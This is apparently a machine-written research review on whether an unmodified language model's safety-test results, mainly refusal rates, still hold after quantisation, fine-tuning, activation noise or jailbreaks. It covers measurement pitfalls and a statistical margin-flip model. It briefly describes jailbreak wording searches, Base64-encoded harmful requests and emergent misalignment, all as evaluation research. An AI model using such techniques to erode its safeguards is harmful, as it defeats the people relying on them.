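# Do safety tests of an unmodified language model predict its behaviour once its capabilities are impaired?

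## What is being predicted, and from what

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Before releasing a chat model, the developer usually tests it for safety, and much of that testing consists of sending it harmful requests and counting how many it declines. The developer tests the model as trained, but many people run a compressed copy that fits on a laptop or a version that somebody has trained further for their own purposes. Researchers have studied whether the original test results still apply to those versions, and have reached different conclusions.

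Here, "baseline" means the unmodified model or any safety score measured on it. A perturbation is any change to the model's weights, internal computations, numerical precision or input that may alter its behaviour. A perturbation is capability-degrading if it makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share that it fulfils, whether or not anyone has used a trick to make it comply.

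The compressed copy is the everyday case. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, reports that a third party often makes such a copy with a single command, checks at most that it is still capable, and leaves its refusals "taken on trust". Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that three such groups, which repackage other developers' models, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Further training is more common than compression if one counts files instead of downloads. A table on the site, *hf derivatives monthly*, lists 134,553 derivatives of Qwen, a model family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Only 9,564 of these are compressed copies, and nearly all the rest are products of further training.

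### How a model comes to refuse

In pretraining, a model learns to continue text from a very large collection. The resulting base model can write but has not been trained on which requests to refuse. The developer then trains it on example conversations so that it answers questions, and adds safety training during or after that stage.

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common methods of training a model to refuse harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies harmful requests with written refusals, and training raises the probability of each token in those refusals. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that refusals typically make up about 10% of the instruction data. In preference optimisation, the developer supplies a refusal and a compliant reply to the same request, and training raises the probability of the refusal relative to the compliant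 reply.

Both methods change the probabilities of the model's responses rather than adding a separate filter. After a request for a bomb recipe, for example, "I can't help with that" becomes a much more likely opening than "Sure". The model stores this tendency in the same weights it uses for everything else, and *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the adjustments as relatively small. This is the basic reason to worry about later changes to the weights.

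Some of the refusals that a safety test measures would have been there without any safety training. Yu and colleagues put harmful requests to three base models, which have had no safety training. Llama-3-8B (the "8B" means eight billion weights) refused 48% of the requests, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 35% and Mistral-7B refused 16%.

### What people do to the model afterwards

Quantisation stores a model's weights in fewer bits than the original, which usually has 16 per weight. To make a 4-bit copy in the format that Kaya mainly studied, a conversion program splits the weights into groups of 64, spaces sixteen values evenly across each group's range, and rounds every weight to the nearest value. No weight changes by more than half the spacing between values, but each bit removed roughly doubles that spacing. The copy needs about a quarter of the memory and is nearly as capable. Some systems also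 quantise activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it runs.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that requires less computation. It leaves the original weights fixed, trains two thin matrices, and adds their product to a layer's weights. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and matrices of rank 16, that means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. Fine-tuning fits awkwardly in this list because it normally makes the model better at a chosen task, and may or may not make it worse at others. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research, including cases in which safety declined although the training data contained nothing harmful.

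Activation noise means adding random numbers to the activations while the model runs. Hardware faults can have a similar effect, but activation noise is mostly a laboratory tool. The experimenter can adjust the amount of damage, and random noise, unlike a training set, contains nothing that could teach a model to comply.

A jailbreak changes a model's input without changing the model itself. The user rewrites or disguises a harmful request, or runs an automated search for wording that the model won't refuse. Some jailbreaks also impair the model's reasoning, so they count as capability-degrading perturbations.

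### Four meanings of "predicts"

A developer who says the baseline predicts an altered copy's behaviour could mean any of four things, and the same evidence can refute one while supporting another.

In its most literal form, the claim is that the rate stays the same, so a model that refused 90% of harmful requests still refuses about 90% once impaired. To check this, researchers give both versions the same prompts and compute the shift, the difference between the two rates. A shift in either direction refutes the claim if it is too large to be chance. In Kaya's experiments, the original Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 45.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts and its 4-bit copy fulfilled 34.8%, so the baseline rate was a wrong prediction even though the copy complied less. Failing to find a shift does not establish that the rate is unchanged, because a small test can miss a real change. Kaya calls the rates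 equivalent only where the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely within five points of zero.

A rate can also stay constant while the responses to many individual prompts change. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) quantised a model's cache, the store of earlier activations that it uses while writing. Mixtral-8x7B refused 72.7% of 520 harmful requests both before and after its cache was quantised to 4 bits. But after quantisation it complied with 10.6% of the requests it had previously refused, about 40 of them, so roughly as many must have changed from compliance to refusal. Churn is the share of prompts whose label changes in either direction. Kaya measured churn of 3% to 10% even in 8-bit copies, whose rates did not shift significantly.

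Someone choosing between models may need only their safety ranking to hold, not the rate itself, so that the safest original yields the safest copy. A reversal refutes this claim if the gaps before and after impairment are both too wide to be chance. Rankings hold easily when the models start far apart. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), five models refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of harmful medical requests, a spread wider than any change that quantisation caused. In the cache experiments, the only two of the six models to swap places at 4 bits had started less than a point apart. At 3 bits, however, DeepSeek-7B fell from 93.8% refusal to 47.7%, while Mistral-7B went from 63.1% to 63.5%, so a buyer who had picked DeepSeek-7B over Mistral-7B on the baseline scores would have ended up with the less safe copy.

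It might also be possible to predict which prompts will fail once the model is impaired. One method is to measure the original's decision margin, meaning how strongly it prefers refusing to complying, and list the prompts where that preference is weak. If a random list of the same length caught as many of the later failures, the claim would be false. The clearest figures come from *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), which studies models choosing among fixed answers rather than refusal. One model gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions, and those questions included between 86% and 100% of the answers that changed, depending on the compressed copy. For refusal, Kaya cites a similar finding by Razan and Shivam, that the most weakly held refusals are the ones that break. Such a list can correctly predict which prompts fail even when the refusal rate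 changes, since the rate may drop by 30 points with every failure on a listed prompt. But the usual safety test doesn't provide the margins needed to make the list, because it records only "refused" or "complied".

The fourth claim is that retained capability implies retained safety. It predicts a copy's safety from the baseline's safety score and a check that the copy still works well. People implicitly rely on this claim when they test a compressed copy for quality and then release it. Copies that stay good at their tasks but stop refusing would refute it. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, looked for such cases among 45 quantised copies of six models. In nine, text quality stayed within two points of the baseline or improved, while refusal fell by 12 to 68 points. In a milder case from the clinical study, Qwen2.5-7B kept its medical accuracy better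 than any other model there, but its refusal rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7% at 4 bits.

With nine exceptions among 45 copies, the rule is not reliable enough to justify skipping the safety test, which is what people use it for. Capability and safety can still be loosely correlated. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, heavier activation noise generally lowered accuracy and increased compliance with harmful requests.

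### Weakened or vanished

When a refusal rate falls, the raw number does not reveal how much of the safety training has gone. For that one needs to know what the model would have refused anyway. A simple measure is the retained share:

retained share = (rate after − rate without safety training) / (rate before − rate without safety training)

A hypothetical model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and 60% after some perturbation. The same model without safety training refuses 10%. Safety training therefore added 80 percentage points, of which 50 remain after the perturbation, so the retained share is 50/80, or 62.5%. A share near 100% means the safety behaviour has held, a share near zero means it has been lost, and anything clearly in between counts as weakened. This report uses this measure for clarity, but it is not standard in the field.

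The result depends heavily on the last of the three rates. If the model without safety training had refused 48%, as Llama-3-8B did for Yu and colleagues, the same fall from 90% to 60% would leave only 12 of the 42 points that safety training added, or 29%. The choice of model to represent "without safety training" also matters. A base model is the usual choice, but it has not been trained to answer questions either, so the comparison never fully isolates the effect of safety training.

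The formula works equally well with attack success rates (ASRs), and published figures allow a rough estimate. Liu and colleagues measured an ASR of 10.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and 21.0% after quantising its weights to 4 bits. Yu and colleagues measured 48.4% for the base model on the same benchmark. These figures give a retained share of about 73%, even though quantisation nearly doubled the ASR. The two teams did not use identical prompts and grading, so the estimate is good only to an order of magnitude.

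The retained share is meaningful only for a model that still answers harmless questions and writes sensible replies. A model that refuses everything scores above 100% (112.5% in the invented example), though it has become useless. Researchers have to measure refusals of harmless requests, called over-refusal, separately. A model that writes nonsense is harder to score, because the judge (the model or person that labels the replies) may label nonsense either safe or unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions until it answered harmful requests with single letters, and their automated judge labelled many of those letters unsafe.

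### Which models, and which behaviour

Most of the evidence concerns refusal in small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers cannot quantise or add noise to a model available only through a company's website, and small models take little compute to test hundreds of times. Kaya used models with 3 to 4 billion weights, Vishnubhotla and colleagues used models with 1 to 8 billion, and Kadadekar's largest had about 7 billion. The strongest commercial models are far larger, and results from small models, whether reassuring or worrying, may not apply to them.

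Most studies measure refusal because it is easy to count. Researchers have studied honesty and bias less, and have studied even less how altered models behave as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. Kadadekar included truthfulness and bias, but left out leaks of private data, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and every language except English. Results for refusal may not carry over to these other areas. In *QuantiBias* (2026), refusal stayed intact as precision fell, but bias in open-ended answers got worse, which a refusal test would have missed.

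## Measuring safety in a model that has been damaged

Refusal is the easiest of these behaviours to count, but even refusals are hard to score once a model is damaged. One prompt that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used describes a murder and asks for a guide to destroying the evidence. The original Llama-3.1-8B opened with a refusal but then gave cleaning tips. After fine-tuning on true-or-false reading questions, the model replied "FALSE", which is neither a refusal nor any help in hiding a crime.

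Researchers disagree on whether to count an incoherent reply as safe. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) tells its judge to count incoherent or nonsensical replies as safe, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues also think "safe" is the better label. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety test for African languages, does not accept a reply as evidence of safe behaviour if it avoids harm only because it is incoherent, irrelevant or incomplete. The first rule is reasonable for estimating how much harm the damaged model does as it stands, because nonsense gives nobody dangerous help. But nonsense doesn't show that the model would refuse a request it had understood, so the second rule suits testing whether the safety training survived.

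If the judge counts nonsense as safe, a damaged model can appear to have become safer. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) sent 300 harmful requests to each of five small models, in plain text and then in altered forms. The models fulfilled 343 of the 1,500 plain requests. When Maddula encoded those 343 requests in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, none produced harmful help, but only 34 produced safe responses. Ten replies were too garbled or incomplete to classify, and in the other 299 cases the model failed to understand the request. Mistral 7B, for example, answered a request about attacking a database with a recipe for tomato sauce.

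Maddula separated these cases with four labels: harmful compliance, safe response, comprehension failure and indeterminate. The figure of 299 may be somewhat too high, because the automated judge chose "comprehension failure" more readily than the human who checked its work. A test that recorded only harmful compliance would still have shown a perfect improvement. A check for fluent text would not have helped much either, because the recipe is fluent.

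### Eighty fine-tuning runs

The opposite mistake, labelling nonsense as unsafe, can make a model look far more dangerous than it is. Vishnubhotla and colleagues came across it while testing how fine-tuning on harmless data affects safety. They trained four models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) on five datasets: general instructions, school mathematics, science questions with worked reasoning, multiple-choice science questions, and true-or-false reading questions. They trained each combination with four LoRA settings, adding matrices of rank 16 or 64 either to two kinds of attention layer or to all the linear layers, for a total of 80 runs. Each run made five passes (epochs) through the data, and they tested the model after each one.

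The safety test consisted of 1,840 harmful requests from four existing benchmarks. The main judge was Llama Guard 3, a Meta classifier that labels replies as safe or unsafe. The team also measured task accuracy and the perplexity of the replies. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a second language model, in this case GPT-2, and high perplexity is a rough sign of incoherence.

The share of replies labelled harmful depended heavily on the format of the training data. Llama Guard labelled 6.8% of the original Qwen3-8B's replies harmful, compared with 7.0% for the most accurate version trained on mathematics and 35.8% for the one trained on multiple-choice science. For Qwen3-4B, the share was 27.0% originally, 8.5% after training on mathematics and 48.7% after multiple-choice science. Vishnubhotla and colleagues traced the increases after multiple-choice training to one-letter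 replies, which Llama Guard often labelled unsafe. For Qwen3-4B, the share labelled harmful also tended to rise with perplexity. They concluded that Llama Guard's labels were reflecting lost capability rather than lost safety, and they recommend reporting perplexity beside every safety score. They also suggest rewriting the harmful requests in the format of the training task, so that a one-letter reply is a meaningful answer.

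The result also depended on when training stopped. Harmfulness generally rose in the first epoch or two and then fell, while accuracy on the task kept improving. By the fifth epoch both 8B models were mostly back near their original rates, although the Qwen models fluctuated widely on the two short-answer datasets. Only Llama-3.2-1B ended with a higher rate on average. A researcher who trained for one epoch might report a loss of safety that a developer training for the best accuracy would not see. The team could not explain why harmfulness fell again.

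Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard with a second evaluator on the models trained on general instructions, which mostly still wrote coherent text. The second evaluator comes with SORRY-Bench, one of the four benchmarks. It labels whether a reply fulfils the request, while Llama Guard labels whether the reply is harmful. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates. In Llama-3.2-1B the two rates often moved in opposite directions, with harmfulness falling between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose. The choice of prompts could also reverse a conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics finished well below its baseline on the SORRY-Bench requests but above it on another set.

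A compliance evaluator and a toxicity detector can rate the same reply differently and both be right, because they measure different things. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use on a relative at dinner. One produced a list of slurs and the other a mild remark about the economy. The SORRY-Bench evaluator counted both replies as compliance, but a separate toxicity detector scored the slurs 0.90 and the remark 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A weakened model may agree to more harmful requests but be too incompetent to do much harm.

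Misjudging incoherent text can also make a defence look more effective than it is. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weight changes from training to keep them close to those that originally made the model safe. In Llama-3.2-1B trained on multiple-choice science, its safest version cut the harmful share from 10.7% to 3.1%. But SafeLoRA also made that model's output more coherent, so some of the gain may have come from the judge having more readable text to assess. In other cases, the defence clearly made the model less accurate. In Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, the safest version lowered the harmful share from 6.9% to 2.5%, but accuracy fell from 68.5% to 49.7%.

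### When a judge's mistakes matter

An imperfect judge is not always a problem for a comparison, because some of its mistakes affect both versions equally. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, worked out when they do harm. Let π be the true refusal rate, s the share of real refusals that the judge recognises, and c the share of other replies that it correctly labels as not refusing. Then:

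measured refusal rate = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

Writing π′, s′ and c′ for the same quantities in the altered model, the measured change is:

(s + c − 1)(π′ − π) + (s′ − s)π′ − (c′ − c)(1 − π′)

If the judge is equally accurate on both models, the last two terms are zero. The first term is the true change multiplied by a constant, which lies between 0 and 1 for any judge better than chance. The judge's errors can then make a real change look smaller but cannot reverse it or create a false one. If the judge's accuracy differs between the models, the last two terms can reverse a real change or make one appear where there is none.

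Suppose a model refuses 80% of requests both before and after damage. The judge never mistakes another reply for a refusal, but it recognises 95% of the original model's refusals and only 85% of the damaged model's, because their wording is odd. The measured refusal rate then falls from 76% to 68%, even though the model refuses as often as before.

Abbas and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. Their first refusal detector searched for standard phrases and missed many refusals from one model family because that family used a curly apostrophe. With a corrected detector, they measured a 4.7-point fall in refusal after 4-bit quantisation. After using human labels to correct for the remaining mistakes, they estimated that refusal had fallen by 3.6 points and harmful compliance had risen by 2.6. Safety still got worse by this estimate, but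 harmful compliance rose by little more than half as much as the fall in detected refusals suggested.

Even the corrected estimate assumes that, among replies with the same automated label, the share that was really harmful was the same before and after quantisation. Abbas and colleagues checked this against 51 human labels, which gave an interval of −23 to +31 points for the difference. If the share had been 2.6 points lower after quantisation, that would have been enough to erase the estimated rise in harm.

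### How much is luck

Part of a measured change comes from chance. A model usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable tokens more often. The random choices depend on a starting number called a seed. Training also uses a seed, for instance to shuffle the data, so the same training procedure can produce different models when the seeds differ.

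Fraser and colleagues measured both kinds of chance variation. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples from each of two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They repeated every run with five seeds and saved the model after each of five epochs, which gave 100 checkpoints. Another 50 came from training the Llama model on answers it had written itself. They then gave the models the 440 SORRY-Bench requests and judged the responses with that benchmark's evaluator.

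Training on the original datasets substantially increased compliance in every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the increase was less certain. After four epochs on Dolly, one Llama model fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests, and another that differed only in its training seed fulfilled 82%. Anyone comparing two defences with a single run of each could mistake that gap for a real advantage. Repeated tests of the same checkpoint at temperature 0.7 also gave different scores, and the spread was generally wider for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user for requesting a racist message on one attempt and wrote the message on another.

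Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased average compliance in the Llama models and had no visible effect in the Mistral models. For Llama, the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a single run could have shown the opposite. The content of the training data mattered far more than temperature. Llama models trained on their own answers complied much less than those trained on the datasets' answers to the same questions. This suggests that the new content caused most of the damage and the fine-tuning procedure itself caused little.

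Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and its compliance fell below the original model's. They suspect that OpenAI applies extra safeguards. If so, the comparison measured those safeguards as well as the effect of training.

Fraser and colleagues found that compliance kept rising or stayed level over the five epochs, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues reported a later recovery. The results may differ partly because the studies used different judges. Fraser and colleagues counted fulfilled requests, and by that measure Vishnubhotla and colleagues' smallest Llama model also got worse with training. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also differed tenfold between the studies.

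Unmodified models can also respond inconsistently to the same harmful request. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four unmodified models with 7 to 12 billion weights on 876 harmful requests. Each model responded to every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, the responses to 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one of the labels "refuse", "partial" and "comply". For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with mixed labels across the five seeds was 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1.

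Those figures overstate how often a model swings between safe and unsafe. When Larsen merged "partial" with "refuse", the average share of requests with mixed labels dropped from 24.9% to 11.4%. The judge was also inconsistent. Qwen2.5-7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests at temperature 0, and the judge labelled the identical replies differently in nine of those cases. For Llama-3.1-8B, the label of a single reply matched the majority label of five replies 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Finding out which prompts a damaged model now fails on therefore requires first establishing how reliably the original handled them.

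### Lost ability or changed behaviour

Losing capabilities can make a model give bad answers even when its willingness to do harm hasn't changed. A model that has forgotten a fact will state a falsehood, and an honesty test may count that against it. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a check for this into a benchmark of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, leads it to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

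One study fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after. It also tested each model's science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following before and after, and averaged the changes in the three scores. Where scores fell by more than five percentage points on average and misalignment rose, the study flagged the result as possibly confounded, meaning that lost ability might explain some of the rise.

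The check flagged two models. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points of capability and had by far the largest rise in misalignment, 0.565 on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible result. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points, and its misalignment rose by 0.217. The larger Gemma-3-12B had nearly the same rise, 0.220, although its capability improved slightly. Lost capability therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but the check does not show how much of Ministral's rise it accounts for. The check is only a coarse warning, and averaging its three tests can also hide a large loss on one of them.

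Domingues and colleagues scored only coherent replies, which can raise the measured compliance rate even when the model gives no more harmful answers. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and fulfils 10. After damage, it refuses 50, fulfils 10 and writes nonsense for 40. Compliance among coherent replies has risen from 10% to 17%, although the number of harmful answers is the same. In the benchmark, the coherent share of Qwen3-8B's replies fell by 26.5 points, and Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining replies may be a skewed sample. It is safer to report refusals, harmful answers and nonsense as shares of all prompts. As a further precaution, *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) counts a reply as harmful only if it is both unsafe and coherent, and checks the main results with a second judge.

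### A fair comparison, step by step

The researcher decides how large a change would matter, say five points in either direction, and writes down this equivalence margin before seeing any results. Otherwise, the researcher may be tempted to choose a margin that the data satisfy.

Both versions then receive the same prompts under the same conditions, including temperature, maximum length and the way the software groups prompts for processing. The grouping can affect results with one common 8-bit method. When Abbas and colleagues shuffled 520 prompts, the refusal label changed on 35 of them for an 8-bit copy of SmolLM2-1.7B and on one for the 16-bit original.

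Suppose a test uses 100 harmful prompts. After the alteration, 20 replies change from refusal to compliance and 10 change the other way. The shift is 10 percentage points, the net rise in compliance, and the churn is 30%, the share of labels that changed.

Because both models received the same prompts, the researcher can use McNemar's test, which ignores the 70 prompts that kept their label and checks whether the 20 to 10 split among the rest is too uneven to be chance. Thirty tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time, so the evidence for a real shift is weak. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −1 to +21 points, which extends far beyond five points, so the result doesn't show that the models are equivalent either. With 400 prompts and the same proportions, the split would be 80 to 40 and the interval about 5 to 15 points, which would be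 hard to attribute to chance.

Researchers also need a null, a variant of the model that should behave almost exactly like the original. Kaya used 8-bit copies. For fine-tuning, a model trained on its own answers can serve a similar purpose, and Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same questions with good answers in place of bad ones. Suppose the null in the invented test switches 8 replies to compliance and 7 to refusal. Its churn is 15%, half the altered model's, and its net shift is only one point. Researchers must check that the null does behave almost like the original, because an 8-bit copy may not. In Abbas and colleagues' experiments, SmolLM2-1.7B refused about ten points more often at 8 bits than at 16.

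A comparison also needs several seeds. If people will use the model at a temperature above 0, the test should sample several replies to each prompt at that temperature. If the comparison involves fine-tuning, it also needs several training runs, because extra replies from one trained model don't measure how much results vary between runs.

Harmless prompts test for over-refusal, and the results should be reported for each model because opposite changes can cancel out in an average. Abbas and colleagues used 250 safe requests that resemble dangerous ones. Across their eight models, the average refusal rate on these requests barely changed after 4-bit quantisation, from 18.6% to 19.1%. But the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

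The next step is to check whether the replies make sense and address the request, and to run ordinary capability tests. Suppose 8 of the 20 replies the judge called newly compliant are nonsense. Refusals have still fallen by ten, but usable harmful answers have risen by only two, because the model gives 12 real new ones and now refuses 10 requests it used to answer. Someone worried about the safety training would look at the fall in refusals, while someone worried about immediate misuse would look at the rise in usable harmful answers.

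People should then label a sample of replies without knowing which version wrote them. Replies whose automated label changed are the most informative because they produce the shift, and a random selection of the rest can reveal mistakes the judge made on both versions. Kaya labelled replies in roughly this way. Human labels can also be wrong. The two annotators in Abbas and colleagues' study agreed only modestly before they settled their differences, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 0 is agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

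Finally, the researcher checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the shift fits inside the margin, as Kaya did. The higher the churn, the more prompts it takes to show that the altered model's refusal rate has not changed. Even if the measured shift is exactly zero, the test needs about 110 prompts when churn is 10% and about 325 when it is 30%.

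## Theory: why safety might survive small changes and fail under large ones

Two models can both refuse every harmful request in a test even though one came much closer to complying. The simplest theory of how damage affects safety starts from this difference in decision margin.

### The margin model

Let r be the probability that the model's reply to a harmful request opens with a refusal, and c the probability that it opens with compliance. The margin, m, is ln(r/c). At temperature 0 the model refuses whenever m is positive. A refusal is about seven times as probable as compliance at m = 2, and about 1.6 times as probable at m = 0.5.

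A perturbation shifts the margin by some amount ε, which differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose these shifts follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ. A refusal turns into compliance when ε is negative and larger in size than m, so

P(flip) = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Only the ratio of margin to noise matters. A refusal two noise units from the line flips 2.3% of the time, a refusal one unit away flips 16% of the time, and a refusal right on the line flips half the time.

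Two invented models, A and B, both refuse every harmful prompt, so a developer who compared only their pass rates would call them equally safe. Model A has a margin of 2 on half of the prompts and 0.5 on the other half. A perturbation with σ = 1 flips 2.3% of the refusals with the larger margin and 30.9% of those with the smaller one, or about 17% overall. With σ = 2, the figures are 15.9% and 40.1%, or 28% overall. Model B has margins of 4 and 2, and loses about 1% of its refusals at σ = 1 and 9% at σ = 2.

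The formula also covers requests that the original model fulfilled, with the size of the margin in place of m, but for these requests the noise creates refusals. Noise that favours neither refusal nor compliance can therefore still change the overall refusal rate. A model that refuses every request can only lose refusals, while one that starts with a balanced mix of refusals and compliance may change many of its decisions without changing its refusal rate.

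A tester who cannot see the probabilities can still learn something about the margins by sampling. If refusing and complying are the only options, a model with margin m refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)) at temperature 1. Model A would then refuse 75% of the time and model B 93%, although both score 100% at temperature 0. Larsen's mixed labels became more common as temperature rose, as one would expect if some refusals have small margins.

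The formula makes assumptions that may not hold for real refusals. It treats a reply as a single choice made at the start, but a model can open with a refusal and then help anyway. It also gives the average loss across possible sets of rounding errors, while a compressed copy has one fixed set. If those errors shifted every margin in model A by the same amount, with σ = 1, then 69% of possible copies would lose no refusals, 29% would lose all the weak ones, and 2% would lose all refusals. The average loss would still be 17%, although no single copy would lose that share.

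The assumption that the noise is centred on zero matters most under heavy damage. However large σ becomes, Φ(−m/σ) never exceeds one half, so zero-centred noise cannot take a model from refusing every prompt to refusing fewer than half. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports that Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals with a 3-bit cache and 91.8% with a 2-bit one, and attributes such jumps to narrow margins. Under this formula, narrow margins alone cannot explain the 91.8% loss. Either the damage also shifted most prompts towards compliance, or the damaged model wrote text that the judge counted as compliance.

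### How well the formula fits

The most thorough test of the formula uses reward models, which score replies and help developers train chat models or choose among drafts. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (*The Vulnerability Window*, 2026) quantised eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, using four 4-bit methods. Here the margin is the difference between two replies' scores, and a flip means the quantised model prefers the reply that the original model scored lower. The team measured σ from how much the margins changed, without fitting it to the flips.

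Across 30 combinations of model and method, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips had margins within two noise units of zero, as the formula predicted. However, the formula overestimated the number of flips in all 30 combinations. On comparisons that the team had not used to measure σ, it predicted that one 4-bit method would flip 11.8% of the smallest model's decisions, but the method flipped only 7.5%. For the 8-billion-weight model in the same family, it predicted 2.1%, and the actual figure was 1.2%. Shewale and colleagues could not explain the overestimate.

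Three chat models were also tested as judges, which read two replies and name the better one. These judges are closer to a model that refuses, because they choose words instead of producing a score. The formula predicted too few flips for these judges in two of six cases. In the worst case, it predicted that 23.6% of Qwen2.5-3B's verdicts would flip, but 37.6% did. Some of the verdicts that flipped had margins of three to five noise units, where a bell curve allows almost no flips. A developer who used the formula to certify a compressed chat model could therefore be too optimistic.

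Shewale and colleagues then tested how much the formula adds to the margin alone. Given one decision that flipped and one that did not, the flipped one had the smaller margin 92.7% of the time on a standard benchmark for reward models. Any formula in which larger margins mean fewer flips produces the same ranking. The formula was worse than a simple count at predicting how many decisions would flip. When the team measured the flip rate on 200 sample problems and assumed the same rate for the rest, their prediction was off by 0.99 points on average, compared with 2.35 points for the formula. The formula did better than the count when the new problems differed from the sample, because a count does not account for different margins. An ordinary logistic curve fitted to the margins did about as well as the formula.

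They also found that, within one model family, the noise from one 4-bit method was 34% as large as the spread of margins in the smallest model but only 10% as large in the largest. Most of the safety evidence comes from small models, so if refusals behave the same way, that evidence would overstate the risk of compressing large ones.

The bell curve fitted better in *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026), which tested language models that fill in many words at once rather than writing from left to right. With σ fitted to the data, the predicted flip rate differed from the observed rate by an average of 0.1 percentage points in one model and 0.8 in the other. Among choices with margins below 0.1, 47% flipped in one model and 51% in the other, close to the predicted 50%.

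The theory also predicts that near-ties will be unstable even without quantisation, since any tiny change in the arithmetic can tip them. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* measured this on 2,400 decisions by each of two models. Restarting the server, changing the software or changing the batch size flipped between 0% and 0.92% of the decisions, whereas 4-bit quantisation flipped 3.5% to 5.8%. When the larger model ran in one 4-bit format on three separately started servers, the number of decisions that differed from the original model's was almost constant, at 137, 139 and 137. Chance had some effect on which near-ties flipped, since up to 22 decisions differed between any two of the servers.

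For small σ, averaging the formula over all prompts gives a useful approximation:

share of decisions flipped ≈ 0.4 × σ × (density of margins at zero)

The density is the share of prompts per unit of margin next to the line. Prompts with large margins don't affect the losses, which grow in proportion to the noise. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) tested a more general version of this on 802 altered copies of 19 models. The alterations included quantisation, deleted weights, deleted layers and random noise. A flip meant that the model's most probable next token had changed.

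Felicio found that these very different alterations had similar effects. Where the original was close to a tie, they lowered the margin about as often as they raised it, with a median share of 50.4%. The flip rate was close to the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the token probabilities. Their ratio had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. The small-noise approximation failed at 2 bits, where 94% to 100% of token choices changed. These rates don't contradict the ceiling of one half, because a model choosing among thousands of tokens can switch from one token to many others.

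None of these experiments measured refusals, and although they found no average shift in either direction on ordinary text, that may not hold for harmful requests. They do support the central idea that the original model's margins indicate which decisions are at risk, but the bell curve gives only a rough estimate of how many will change.

### What quantisation does to the margins

Quantisation may also change margins systematically. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama propose that it shrinks them roughly in proportion, so that a margin m becomes about c × m + b, with c usually below 1. According to *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, their fitted lines predicted the flip rates of 16 models with a median error of 1.0 point.

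Shrinkage alone cannot flip a refusal, because multiplying a positive margin by 0.8 leaves it positive, but it makes noise more likely to do so. With σ = 0.5, a refusal at m = 1 flips 2.3% of the time, or 5.5% if quantisation first shrinks the margin to 0.8. An offset of b = −0.5 flips every refusal with a margin below 0.5, even without noise or shrinkage.

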